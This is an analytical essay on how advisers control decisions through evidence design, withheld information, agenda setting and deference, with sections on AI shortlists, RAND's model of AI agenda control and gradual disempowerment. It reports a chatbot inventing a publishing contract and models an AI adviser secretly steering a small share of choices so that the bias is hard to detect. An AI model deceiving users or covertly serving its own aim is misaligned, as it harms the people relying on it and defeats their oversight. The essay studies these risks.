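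*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that cheap talk is a better model of AI advisers, because they usually speak after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind themselves to a rule that outsiders can verify. That seems right for a single conversation. But a company that gives millions of people the same AI model has in effect chosen a rule for what each of them will hear, much as a school does with its grades. Unlike employers, who can find out how a school grades, users can rarely find out what rule a model follows. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) separates the problem of an adviser that is free to break its rule from the problem of one that follows a rule the person cannot see.

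### When she does not know the rule

A hidden rule can be worse for the judge than no rule. If she wrongly believes that the prosecutor's tests incriminate only guilty people, he can choose tests that incriminate everybody. She then convicts every defendant and is right only 30% of the time, far below the floor of 70%. She could protect herself by ignoring the tests, but she has no reason to think she should. If she heard many cases, she might become suspicious, because she would expect the tests to incriminate about 30% of defendants and would see them incriminate 100%. A patient deciding whether to have an operation doesn't have a record like this to check.

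True evidence can also mislead people who don't ask how the adviser selected it. Suppose a house has ten features, each equally likely to raise or lower its value by £10,000, and an average house is worth £300,000. A seller shows the buyer only three features and picks good ones whenever he can. About 95% of houses have at least three good features. A buyer who takes three good features at face value and assumes the other seven are average values the house at £330,000. A buyer who knows how the seller chose them values it at about £304,000, because nearly every house could have produced the same list. Across all houses, the trusting buyer's estimates average more than £300,000, so the limit that held the prosecutor to 60% does not apply to her.

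In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) call the trusting reader *naive* and the other *sophisticated*. They study algorithms that pick out a few facts about a case for a person to look at. They mostly assume that the designer and the reader want the same thing. Even when their goals match, a rule meant for sophisticated readers can fail badly with naive ones.

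In a version of one of their examples, a house may or may not have a garage, and it needs either no repairs or £9,000 worth. All four combinations are equally likely, and the algorithm can show only one of the two facts. It shows whether there is a garage if the house has one and needs no repairs, or has none and needs repairs. Otherwise it shows the repair bill. A reader who knows this rule can always work out the missing fact. A naive reader who sees only that there is a garage guesses a repair bill of £4,500, when the actual bill is zero. She would do much better if the algorithm always showed her the bill.

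Guo and Spiess also ran a simulation with data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. The algorithm had to help a simulated naive reader estimate each home's price and other characteristics, but could not show her the price. They scaled her error so that it equaled 1 when she saw nothing.

| What the naive reader sees | Her error |
|---|---|
| The same ten characteristics for every home | 0.39 |
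| All 43 characteristics apart from the price | 0.24 |
| Ten characteristics chosen separately for each home | 0.16 |

Her estimate of the price was more accurate with ten well-chosen facts than with all of them, because some of the others pulled it in the wrong direction. But the algorithm knew the price and chose facts that would lead her towards it. An algorithm with other aims could presumably use the same method to lead her to a different estimate. Guo and Spiess briefly acknowledge that a designer with different aims could deceive readers by leaving out the most relevant facts.

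A sophisticated reader also needs to know what an adviser could have shown her before she can infer anything from what he left out. In theory, a reader who allows for selection never does worse than one who doesn't. On the real housing data, however, the simulated sophisticated reader did slightly worse, with an error of 0.26 instead of 0.25 when she saw three characteristics chosen by the same method. Guo and Spiess attribute this to her model of the housing market, which was only approximately right.

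### When the adviser also shapes her prior

The judge's floor depends on the accuracy of her prior. Suppose the prosecutor's opening remarks raise her belief in the defendant's guilt from 30% to 40% before she sees any evidence, although the true figure is 30%. He can now run tests that incriminate two-thirds of innocent defendants instead of three-sevenths. She then convicts about 77% of defendants, and only 53% of her verdicts are correct. If he raises her belief to 50%, she convicts everyone without any evidence, and 30% of her verdicts are correct.

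Empty remarks would not move a judge who reasoned perfectly. But *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) models *framing*, meaning wording that changes a person's belief before the evidence arrives, possibly in ways that correct reasoning would not justify. For example, an adviser might describe a product or its seller in warmer language. In such a model, the adviser chooses both the person's initial belief and what they then learn.

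Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study advisers and decision makers who start with different beliefs. According to Kamenica, they found that if the decision maker's action depends only on the average of what she expects, the adviser can nearly always gain by designing evidence. Even if she is already mistaken in his favour, and he would not want to show her the whole truth, some partly informative evidence will usually move her further his way.

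A long relationship can have the same effect without any framing. Her prior for today's question comes partly from earlier answers, and if the same adviser gave them, that adviser has already helped to set her floor. In the standard model, the adviser is also her only source of information, as *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) notes, so she cannot run her own test or consult a rival adviser.

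### When silence counts as bad news

In one well-known case, an adviser's control of the evidence gives him no power. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that an adviser who can prove any true claim ends up revealing everything.

Suppose used cars are worth anything from £0 to £10,000, with every value equally likely, and each seller has an inspection report that proves what his car is worth. He can withhold the report but cannot fake it. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay the average, £5,000. Sellers with cars worth more than that would then show their reports. Buyers would realise that the remaining cars were worth £2,500 on average, so sellers with cars worth more than £2,500 would show theirs too. This continues until only the worst car is left, a process economists call *unravelling*. A buyer who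 assumes the worst about any seller who keeps quiet therefore learns what every car is worth.

The argument depends on the buyer knowing that the seller has a report. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces this problem to work by Ronald Dye in the 1980s. If half the sellers have no report and cannot prove it, a seller with a bad report can pretend to be one of them. Buyers then pay about £4,100 for a car when they see no report, and every seller whose report shows a lower value hides it. Similarly, a fund manager can show investors only the recent part of a poor trading record and say that the fund is new.

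Unravelling can fail for other reasons too. Disclosure may be costly, although *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure remains possible as long as the cost never exceeds what the worst information is worth. The sender may also not want to look as good as possible. In an example from *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), a buyer can prove how much she values something before the seller names a price, but if she proves that she values it highly, he will charge her more. And when the receiver has only a few actions to choose from, *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) finds conditions under which a sender who cannot commit does as well as one who can.

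In laboratory games, unravelling usually stops early because receivers are not suspicious enough of silence. They resemble Guo and Spiess's naive reader, and Cai and Wang's receivers, who trusted messages too much. If car buyers assume a car without a report is average, they pay £5,000 for it. Every seller whose car is worth less than that then keeps quiet, and the buyers get cars worth £2,500 on average.

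Suspicion would not help the judge much either. Kamenica and Gentzkow considered a prosecutor who chooses his investigation publicly, sees the results privately, and can then withhold them but not falsify them. The judge assumes the worst about anything he withholds, so he reveals everything, and she still convicts 60% of defendants. Her suspicion makes him disclose his findings, but by then he has already chosen what to leave uninvestigated. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention tobacco companies that commissioned studies of the health effects of smoking. The companies might have found it difficult to suppress or distort the results, but they could limit how precise the studies were from the start.

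## How much power lies in proposing the options?

The prosecutor controlled what the judge learned, but she could still choose either verdict. Other advisers also control the options, as Niskanen's roads bureau did when it offered lawmakers 80 miles or nothing. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much a proposer can gain from such an offer. The gain depends mostly on what happens if the other side says no.

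### Take it or leave it

Suppose a town has a single voter, whose ideal school budget is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. She prefers whichever budget is closer to 50. The school superintendent wants 90, and only he can propose a budget. If the voter rejects his proposal, the town gets the *status quo option*, which is 20.

A budget of 20 is 30 points below her ideal, so she will accept anything up to 80, which is 30 points above it. He proposes 80. She accepts (assuming she says yes when indifferent) and is no better off than if she had refused.

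| Budget if she refuses | Highest budget she accepts | What she gets | Distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The superintendent has power over the voter because only he can make proposals, even though he hides nothing and she makes no mistake. She would choose 50 if anyone offered it. With many voters, he needs only half of their votes, and the deciding voter isn't always the one in the middle.

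Letting the superintendent spend 40 without asking anyone would lower the budget from 80 to 60, even though it seems to give him more power. Romer and Rosenthal raised a similar worry about bills in the US Congress that were meant to eliminate waste by making every federal programme justify its budget from zero at least every five years. If most lawmakers want a programme, and the alternative to the agency's proposal is no programme at all, the agency can ask for more. In another of their examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve, even though the best design for a new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one.

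The voter also has to know what will happen if she refuses. If she believes the status quo is 20 when it is really 40, she will accept 80 and end up 30 points from her ideal instead of 10. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) analyses the case in which only the proposer knows what follows a rejection, so voters have to look for clues in the proposal. Patients are often in this position, because the surgeon who recommends an operation also tells them what will happen without it.

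### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon offered a good test of this theory. School districts there could spend up to a certain amount without a vote, but needed voters' approval to spend more. This limit was based on the district's spending in 1916, increased by 6% a year, so it had little to do with what voters wanted half a century later. In many districts the limit was too low to keep the schools open, and in some it was zero.

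*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. It estimated that schools needed about $211 per student to stay open. After allowing for differences such as income, districts whose fallback budget was just below that level proposed to spend 14.3% more than districts whose fallback was just above it.

Voters also seemed unaware of state aid, which averaged $229 per student. They voted as if rejecting a budget would leave the schools with much less money than it really would, like the voter who thinks the status quo is 20 when it is 40. Ladha and colleagues estimated that each extra dollar of aid raised spending by a dollar and did not lower local taxes.

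Other results fit the theory less well. A superintendent who knew exactly what voters would accept would never lose a vote, but 42 of the 111 districts lost their first. Sixteen of the 42 then proposed the same budget again, three proposed a larger one, and only ten cut it by more than 2%. All 42 eventually passed a budget, perhaps because parents were more likely to vote when the schools might close.

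Above $211, proposed spending also rose with the fallback budget, whereas the simple theory predicts that it would fall. According to the estimates, a district with a fallback of about twice that amount would propose roughly as much as one that faced closure. The theory makes no clear prediction, however, once superintendents are unsure who will vote. The evidence therefore supports the idea that a disastrous alternative gives the proposer power more strongly than it supports the exact pattern in the table.

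Oregon later changed the rule, which gave researchers a better test. From 1987 to 1990, a district that lost a vote could still spend at least as much as it had the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited superintendents' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. Stevens and Mason (1996) studied Oregon votes between 1981 and 1986 in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, and also found that large districts used low fallback budgets to get more than voters wanted. District size seems to matter in New York too, where Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* that large districts behaved more like the superintendent in the example, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the middle voter wanted.

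### Choosing the order of the votes

When a group is choosing, an agenda setter may be able to get his way without leaving any option out. Suppose three councillors are choosing between a park, a library and a swimming pool, and rank them as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Park | Library | Pool |
| Ben | Library | Pool | Park |
| Cara | Pool | Park | Library |

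The park beats the library by two votes to one, the library beats the pool, and the pool beats the park. Political scientists call this a *voting cycle*. A chair who wants the park can hold a vote between the library and the pool first. The library wins that vote, then loses to the park. He could get the library or the pool instead by starting with a different pair.

Cycles can take a group far from where it started. Suppose the councillors have £90,000 to divide among their districts, and the current plan gives each district £30,000. Ann, who now sets the agenda, proposes £59,000 for her own district, £31,000 for Ben's and nothing for Cara's. Ben's district gains £1,000, so he votes for it. Ann then proposes £89,000 for her own district, nothing for Ben's and £1,000 for Cara's, and Cara votes for that. After two votes, Ann's district has nearly all the money, even though a majority of the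 districts gained from each vote.

Richard McKelvey proved a general version of this in 1976. When a policy has two or more dimensions, such as how much to spend on schools and how much on roads, usually no policy can survive a vote against every alternative. McKelvey showed that an agenda setter can then find a series of majority votes that leads from any policy to any other. This doesn't happen with a single budget if each voter prefers budgets closer to her ideal, because the middle voter's ideal beats every other budget.

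The theorem assumes that people consider only the vote in front of them. If Ben had seen the second proposal coming, he would have turned down the extra £1,000. But *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) concludes that foresight doesn't solve the problem when the setter can keep adapting proposals to the results of earlier votes.

In 1978 the economist Charles Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine described how they had tried out agenda power on a flying club by helping to design the agenda it used to choose a new fleet of aircraft. The club chose the fleet Plott and Levine wanted, but this one case is weak evidence because the club might have chosen the same aircraft anyway. They also ran committees in the laboratory, where the agenda did influence what people chose.

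### When only one person decides

An adviser cannot use a voting cycle to steer one person with consistent preferences. Someone who prefers the park to the library and the library to the pool also prefers the park to the pool, so she will end up with the park whatever order the adviser has her compare them in. But she can choose the park only if the adviser includes it among the options. The cardiologist's patient could not have asked for the drug she did not mention, however clear he was about what he wanted.

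An adviser can also add an option to make another look better. Suppose a buyer cannot decide between a cheap flat in the suburbs and an expensive one in the centre. The estate agent shows her a third flat, also central but smaller and more expensive than the second. Nobody would choose it, but it may make the second flat look like good value. Psychologists call the third flat a *decoy*. A buyer whose preferences were fully consistent would ignore it. Some experiments have found that decoys work much less well when products are presented realistically than when they are described by numbers in a table.

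*Defaults* can influence even consistent people, because changing one takes effort. If the voter would rather accept a budget up to 10 points from her ideal of 50 than fill in a form, whoever sets the default can put it anywhere between 40 and 60. The effect can be large. For example, many more employees save for a pension when their employer enrols them automatically, although they are free to leave. The effect varies a lot between settings, and published averages probably exaggerate it, since researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect.

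Having more options does not necessarily help. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that an AI system can influence which careers or ways of life a person thinks are realistic before she starts comparing them, even when she has plenty to choose from. The argument is philosophical, with no measurements, but one of the paper's cases shows that an adviser can also invent options. A chatbot praised the poems of a security guard in Guangdong, China, then promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and told him where to meet an agent and sign. He went, but nobody came, because the chatbot had made up both the appointment and the contract.

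### Why give anyone this power?

Legislatures sometimes choose to give committees the power to propose the options. The US House of Representatives can restrict amendments to a committee's bill, so that members have to accept or reject what the committee wrote. In 1987, Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel argued that this might be in the members' interest, because a committee has little reason to become expert in a subject if everyone else can use what it learns to rewrite its bill.

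The mayor and her engineer show how this works. He always wants the flood wall 10 centimetres too high. Suppose that he doesn't know the right height either unless he carries out a survey, and that the mayor can see whether he has done one. If she listens to his report and then decides for herself, the survey reduces his expected loss from about 0.093 to 0.041, a gain of 0.052. If she accepts whatever he proposes, it reduces his loss from 0.083 to zero. When the survey costs him 0.07 in effort, he will therefore do it only if she gives up the right to change his plan. Her own expected loss is then 0.01 instead of 0.083. (A legislature can still reject the whole bill, which limits how much the committee can ask for.)

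This argument, like Aghion and Tirole's case for leaving subordinates alone, is weak when the adviser is software. But a shorter list may help people choose well. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,600 people, who played 16,000 rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. At each step, the player chose one burning square to put out, while the others could spread the fire to their neighbours.

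An AI trained on the game scored every burning square, and the player could choose only among squares whose scores were close enough to the best one. The researchers varied how close the scores had to be, from a setting where the player could choose any burning square to one where the AI in effect made the decision.

Players did best when they had a small amount of choice. They did 29.65% better than people playing without help and 2.31% better than the AI on its own. Most of the improvement over unaided play therefore came from restricting people to the AI's better options, though their own choices added a little. The players didn't need to judge when to trust the AI, because they couldn't overrule it.

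As Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge, this was one simple game. It also had a score that measured exactly what everyone wanted, and the researchers used the players' results to decide how much choice to give them. If the AI's goal had been mainly to protect the trees in one corner, the same system would have made players protect that corner, and without the score nobody could have told how much worse the players were doing as a result.

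### When an AI draws up the list

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the American policy research organisation RAND, treats control over the options as one of three ways AI could take decisions away from people. The model is about groups. A *decisive coalition* is a set of members who can settle a decision if they agree, and it is *minimal* if losing any one member would end that power. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten.

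The first way is to remove people from the committee, and the second is to give AI systems a vote. If two AIs replace two of the five members, there are still ten minimal coalitions, each with at least one person, but only one consists entirely of people. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking such changes by measuring the size and membership of the minimal coalitions and how decisive coalitions are distributed. In the worst case, a single minimal coalition decides everything.

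The third way is what they call *AI agenda control*, in which an AI has no vote but influences which alternatives reach the voters. It is harder to measure. If an AI picks two proposals for a committee of five people to choose between, the people hold all the power by a simple count of votes. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions. This committee would meet that requirement, even though it could not adopt anything the AI had left out.

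In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this kind of control "practically invisible", since people don't know about the options they never see. He suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Counting overrides has the same weakness that Aghion and Tirole noticed in counts of overruled subordinates. It also misses omissions, because nobody can override a proposal the AI never made. A recruiter who rejects half the candidates on an AI's shortlist may feel in control of the hiring without knowing who else applied. Boudreaux says he writes down his own ideas before asking an AI for any, because he tends to accept what it gives him.

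*Atria Dawn* (2026) has some data on how often AI systems supply the options, which the RAND model lacks. The data come from the development of an AI model for research and engineering, also called Atria Dawn. The developers used AI agents throughout the project and collected 769 task records from 56 participants. For each task, people who had done the work reported who proposed the goals and methods and who made the final choice.

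| | AI proposed, a person chose | A person made the final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Goals or scope | 16.9% | 93.4% |
| Methods or parameters | 55.4% | 85.5% |

AI proposed 64.6% of the methods and made the final choice of method in 9.2% of cases. People made the final choice in 85.5% of cases, and about 65% of the time they chose an AI's suggestion (55.4% of all cases). In Anthropic's count of decisions in Claude Code sessions, people also mostly decided what to do and left much of how to do it to the AI.

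The developers of Atria Dawn conclude that people kept most of the final decisions. People did formally make those decisions, but it is less clear who had control, because the records don't include how many alternatives the AI offered. Someone who chose its suggestion could have compared five methods or approved the only one. But the developers say that most AI proposals were variations on a direction a researcher had already set, which looks more like ordinary reliance on an expert.

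The figures also come from one developer and depend on what participants remembered and reported. A researcher may remember a goal as her own even if it came from an AI's summary of the previous experiment. The amount of work behind each decision was also growing, as the typical number of AI actions per human instruction rose from 11.0 to 28.5 over four weeks in August and September 2026. The developers themselves worry that people could end up as reviewers who can only say "yes".

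### Measuring how much an adviser narrows the choice

If the records had included the number of options at each stage, we could calculate how much of the selecting the AI had done. Selection can be measured in *bits*, each of which halves the number of options. Reducing 1,000 options to 5 takes log₂(1,000/5), or about 7.6 bits, and choosing one of the 5 takes about 2.3. An adviser who draws up a shortlist of 5 has therefore done over three-quarters of the selecting. The person being advised would need a shortlist of about 32 to do half of it herself.

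This calculation treats every option as equally likely to be chosen. But a doctor who leaves out 995 treatments for other diseases has taken away nothing her patient might have wanted. If there was already a 90% chance that the patient would choose one of the remaining five, a version of the measure that accounts for this gives a narrowing of only about 0.15 bits.

Neither version measures whose interests the shortlist served. Suppose the adviser and the person each rank all 1,000 options, and their rankings are unrelated. The adviser shows the person only his own favourites, and she picks the one she likes best.

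| Options he shows | His selection (bits) | Her selection (bits) | Average place of the result in his ranking | Average place in hers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 1 | 500 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 2.3 | 3 | 167 |
| 32 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 16 or 17 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 10.0 | 500 | 1 |

With five options, she gets one in the top sixth of her ranking on average. That may seem good to her if she doesn't know about the 166 options she would have liked more. The adviser always gets one of his top five. If their rankings were identical, the same shortlist would give her the best of all 1,000 options, and if they were exactly opposite, it would give her the 996th best. In each case, the adviser narrows 1,000 options to five, which is 7.6 bits of narrowing.

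## Why would a careful person end up always following a better adviser?

An adviser can gain control even if it shows a person all the evidence and every option. If it is right more often than she is, she may do best to follow it every time. The argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. The adviser is right more often than she is.
2. She cannot pick out its mistakes better than chance.
3. So whenever they disagree, she should follow the adviser.
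4. So her own judgement no longer affects what happens.

Someone who is neither lazy nor gullible can still end up always following a better adviser. Aghion and Tirole's shop owner checked less as her manager improved, but she still decided whenever she knew the payoffs. By contrast, a person who accepts the argument for deferring may work out her own answer every time and then set it aside.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

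Suppose a careful person answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time, while her adviser is right 90% of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning the adviser is no more likely to be wrong on the questions she gets wrong. Out of 100 questions, they disagree on about 34. The adviser is right on about 27 of those and she is right on about 7, so the adviser is right in about 79% of their disagreements.

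| The adviser is right | They disagree | The adviser is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 38% of the time | 63% of the time |
| 90% | 34% | 79% |
| 99% | 30% | 98% |

When two people answer the same yes-or-no questions, the more accurate one is always right in most of their disagreements, whether or not their mistakes are independent. If she is right 70% of the time and the adviser 90%, and she is wrong every time the adviser is wrong, the adviser is right in all their disagreements. If the adviser's mistakes all fall on questions she gets right, it is still right in 75% of them.

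Compromise would also leave her worse off than always following the adviser who is right 90% of the time. If she followed that adviser in a randomly chosen half of their disagreements, she would be right 80% of the time.

### An adviser with a small aim of its own

Now suppose the 99% adviser serves its own aim in 2% of choices, always by recommending the wrong answer. It is still right in about 97% of all choices, and in 93% of those where the two disagree. If all choices matter equally, she is still better off following it than deciding alone. That would remain true until it served itself in about 29% of choices.

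She would also struggle to notice if the adviser were dishonest. If she could check 100 of its answers, she would find about three mistakes on average, compared with one for an honest adviser. But an honest adviser would make three or more mistakes in about 8% of such samples, so she could easily blame the difference on bad luck.

Choices don't all matter equally, though. Suppose an ordinary mistake costs her £100, but a mistake in a choice the adviser cares about costs her £10,000. Over 1,000 choices, always following the adviser would cost her about £201,000, nearly all of it from the 20 choices in which it served itself. Deciding everything alone would cost her about £89,000. In this example, she should stop following the adviser if its self-serving mistakes cost more than about 20 times as much as ordinary ones. An AI system that answered a small firm's tax questions perfectly and steered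 only the firm's choice of bank might pass that threshold.

She can protect herself if she can tell fairly precisely which choices matter most. If she keeps the 50 most important choices for herself, and these include all 20 that the adviser would steer, she does better than the adviser, which would be right on only 59% of the 50. If she can only narrow the important choices down to 100, the adviser would be right on 79% of them, which is better than she would do, so she should follow it. She cannot work out either percentage from the adviser's overall record of 97%.

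### Replacing your reasons or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about what she should do with her own reasons once she recognises a better judge. Lange (2025) sets out both sides in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. According to *preemptionism*, which Lange traces to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, the authority's judgement replaces her own reasons. The main argument for this view is that if the authority has a more reliable track record than she does, mixing in her own opinion can only make her less accurate.

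Jennifer Lackey and others defend the *total-evidence* view, on which a person should treat an expert's opinion as strong evidence but weigh it together with everything else she knows. One reason is that an authority may not have considered something a layperson knows. Lackey also objects that people who grow up trusting a bad authority would have no way to find out that it is bad, because they would have set aside the reasons that might have made them doubt it. A third objection is that someone who replaces her own reasons with a bare verdict has no grounds for her belief. Lange thinks AI makes all three problems worse, since its reasoning is often hidden and its success on average can make it seem infallible.

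In the simple yes-or-no case, she adopts the adviser's answer on both views, because her 70% reliability gives odds of only 7 to 3 for her own answer, while the adviser's 90% gives odds of 9 to 1. The views differ over how confident she should be. On the replacement view, she is always 90% confident. On the total-evidence view, she is 95% confident when she and the adviser agree and 79% confident when they disagree. Suppose a second opinion is worth getting only when the chance of a mistake is above 15%. She would never get one on the replacement view, but on the total-evidence view she would get one whenever they disagreed, so her judgement could still affect the outcome even if she never overruled the adviser herself.

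Lange proposes that people defer to a proven AI by default but withhold deference in four cases:

- The question lies outside the area where the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The person has reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

These exceptions are sensible, but an adviser that steers 2% of choices may not trigger any of them if it works in a familiar area, leaves no visible pattern and has no rival. Lange also believes the rule would preserve people's skills, because they would have to watch for exceptions. But with a good adviser, exceptions might be too rare to give much practice.

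### How well do people overrule AI?

Overruling an adviser that is right 90% of the time helps her only on questions where she is right more than 90% of the time herself. Private knowledge can give her such questions. Suppose that on one question in five she knows something the adviser doesn't and is right 95% of the time, while the adviser is still right 90% of the time. If she overrules it only on those questions, her overall accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. But if she is right only 80% of the time when she feels 95% sure, her overall accuracy falls to 88%. And if the adviser were right 99% of the time, overruling it would lower her accuracy even if she really were right 95% of the time on those questions.

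The gain can be larger when the adviser's record doesn't apply to the person's case. A surgeon who is right about 90% of hand operations may still be wrong about most violinists. A patient who plays the violin would usually do better to tell him so than to silently overrule him. Lange likewise suggests giving an AI the missing facts and asking again. Her knowledge then affects the outcome by changing the advice, if the adviser uses it honestly.

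Doctors given a strong AI adviser have not always benefited much from it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. Doctors who could consult GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, scored 76% on written cases and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors would have done much better by copying its answers. The scores don't show whether they rejected good advice or didn't get it because they asked the wrong questions.

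Other studies in Sánchez's review found the opposite error. People reading scans became much less accurate when an AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, and doctors trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice. Someone who sensibly always follows an adviser that is right 99% of the time will also follow it when it is wrong, so these errors need not be gullibility. An experiment that deliberately supplies wrong advice measures the harm from those mistakes, not whether following the adviser was a bad policy.

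Confidence also affects whether people accept advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with an AI whose advice was always sound. When it advised on every decision, people who rated their own financial skills highly accepted its recommendation 38.2% of the time in the last two tasks, compared with 73.4% for everyone else. Each problem had two equally good answers, and the AI often recommended the one the person hadn't picked, so people who rejected its advice often kept an equally good answer.

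When people were told that the AI advised only when it could help, and it had stayed silent on two of the earlier tasks, the confident group accepted 53.3% of its later advice and the others accepted 68.1%. Wolczynski and colleagues think confident people find it tiring to keep comparing advice with their own judgement. By contrast, the programmers who reviewed AI-written code approved more of it over time, so repeated exposure doesn't always have the same effect.

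These studies support the premise that people are bad at picking out an adviser's mistakes, but they also show that many people don't conclude that they should always follow the adviser. The premise isn't always true, since players in the forest-fire game did slightly better than the AI alone.

### Losing the ability to check

Even if following the adviser is right today, a person may want to be able to stop if the adviser changes. That becomes harder if she loses the skill to decide on her own.

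Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss among doctors at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths, including *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and then used it on some dates and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on days without it in the three months after.

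The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average. Before they had the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. However, the average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

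Something other than AI may have caused the fall, because the study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. The extra work may have left the doctors tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

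In a letter replying to the study *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". Doctors who let the AI watch for growths may pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel. They argue that this is dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

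A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
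| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance changed significantly. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial also left out the smallest growths, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so it could have missed a modest loss. Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the effect.

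Doctors' loss of unaided skill may not matter to patients while the AI is running. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. But their reply to critics raises the possibility that using AI makes doctors worse without it, in which case trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. An adviser could then look better partly because the people it advises have lost skill.

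As a person loses skill, an adviser can also serve itself more often before she would do better deciding alone. In the yes-or-no example, a person who is right 70% of the time does better to follow the 99% adviser as long as it serves itself in fewer than 29% of choices. If her own accuracy falls to 60%, that limit rises to 39%.

### Pressure from others who defer

A person may also keep the skill to overrule an adviser but be afraid to use it. Allan Tucker, another of the experts quoted by the Science Media Centre, said that a doctor who overrules an AI and is wrong has to defend the decision, so agreeing may feel safer. If she follows the AI and it is wrong, she can at least say that she did what her colleagues would have done.

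Competition puts similar pressure on whole organisations. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies which insist on close human oversight will lose out to those that let AI systems decide faster and more cheaply. Suppose two investment firms both want people to check every trade, but checking costs each 5% of its revenue. If one stops checking, it can undercut the other. The second firm then has to stop too or lose its clients, even if its managers think the checks are worth having.

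They also expect people to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, perhaps before it can do so. If a hospital trains fewer doctors to read scans because it expects software to do the job, it will later have fewer people who can tell whether the software works. Any review of the AI's decisions may then depend on other AI systems.

Kulveit and colleagues make these pressures part of a larger argument. They say that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the police and army. If AI replaces human labour and thought, both forms of influence weaken. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to please its citizens, as is already true of some states funded mainly by oil. Politicians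 might still pass laws but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

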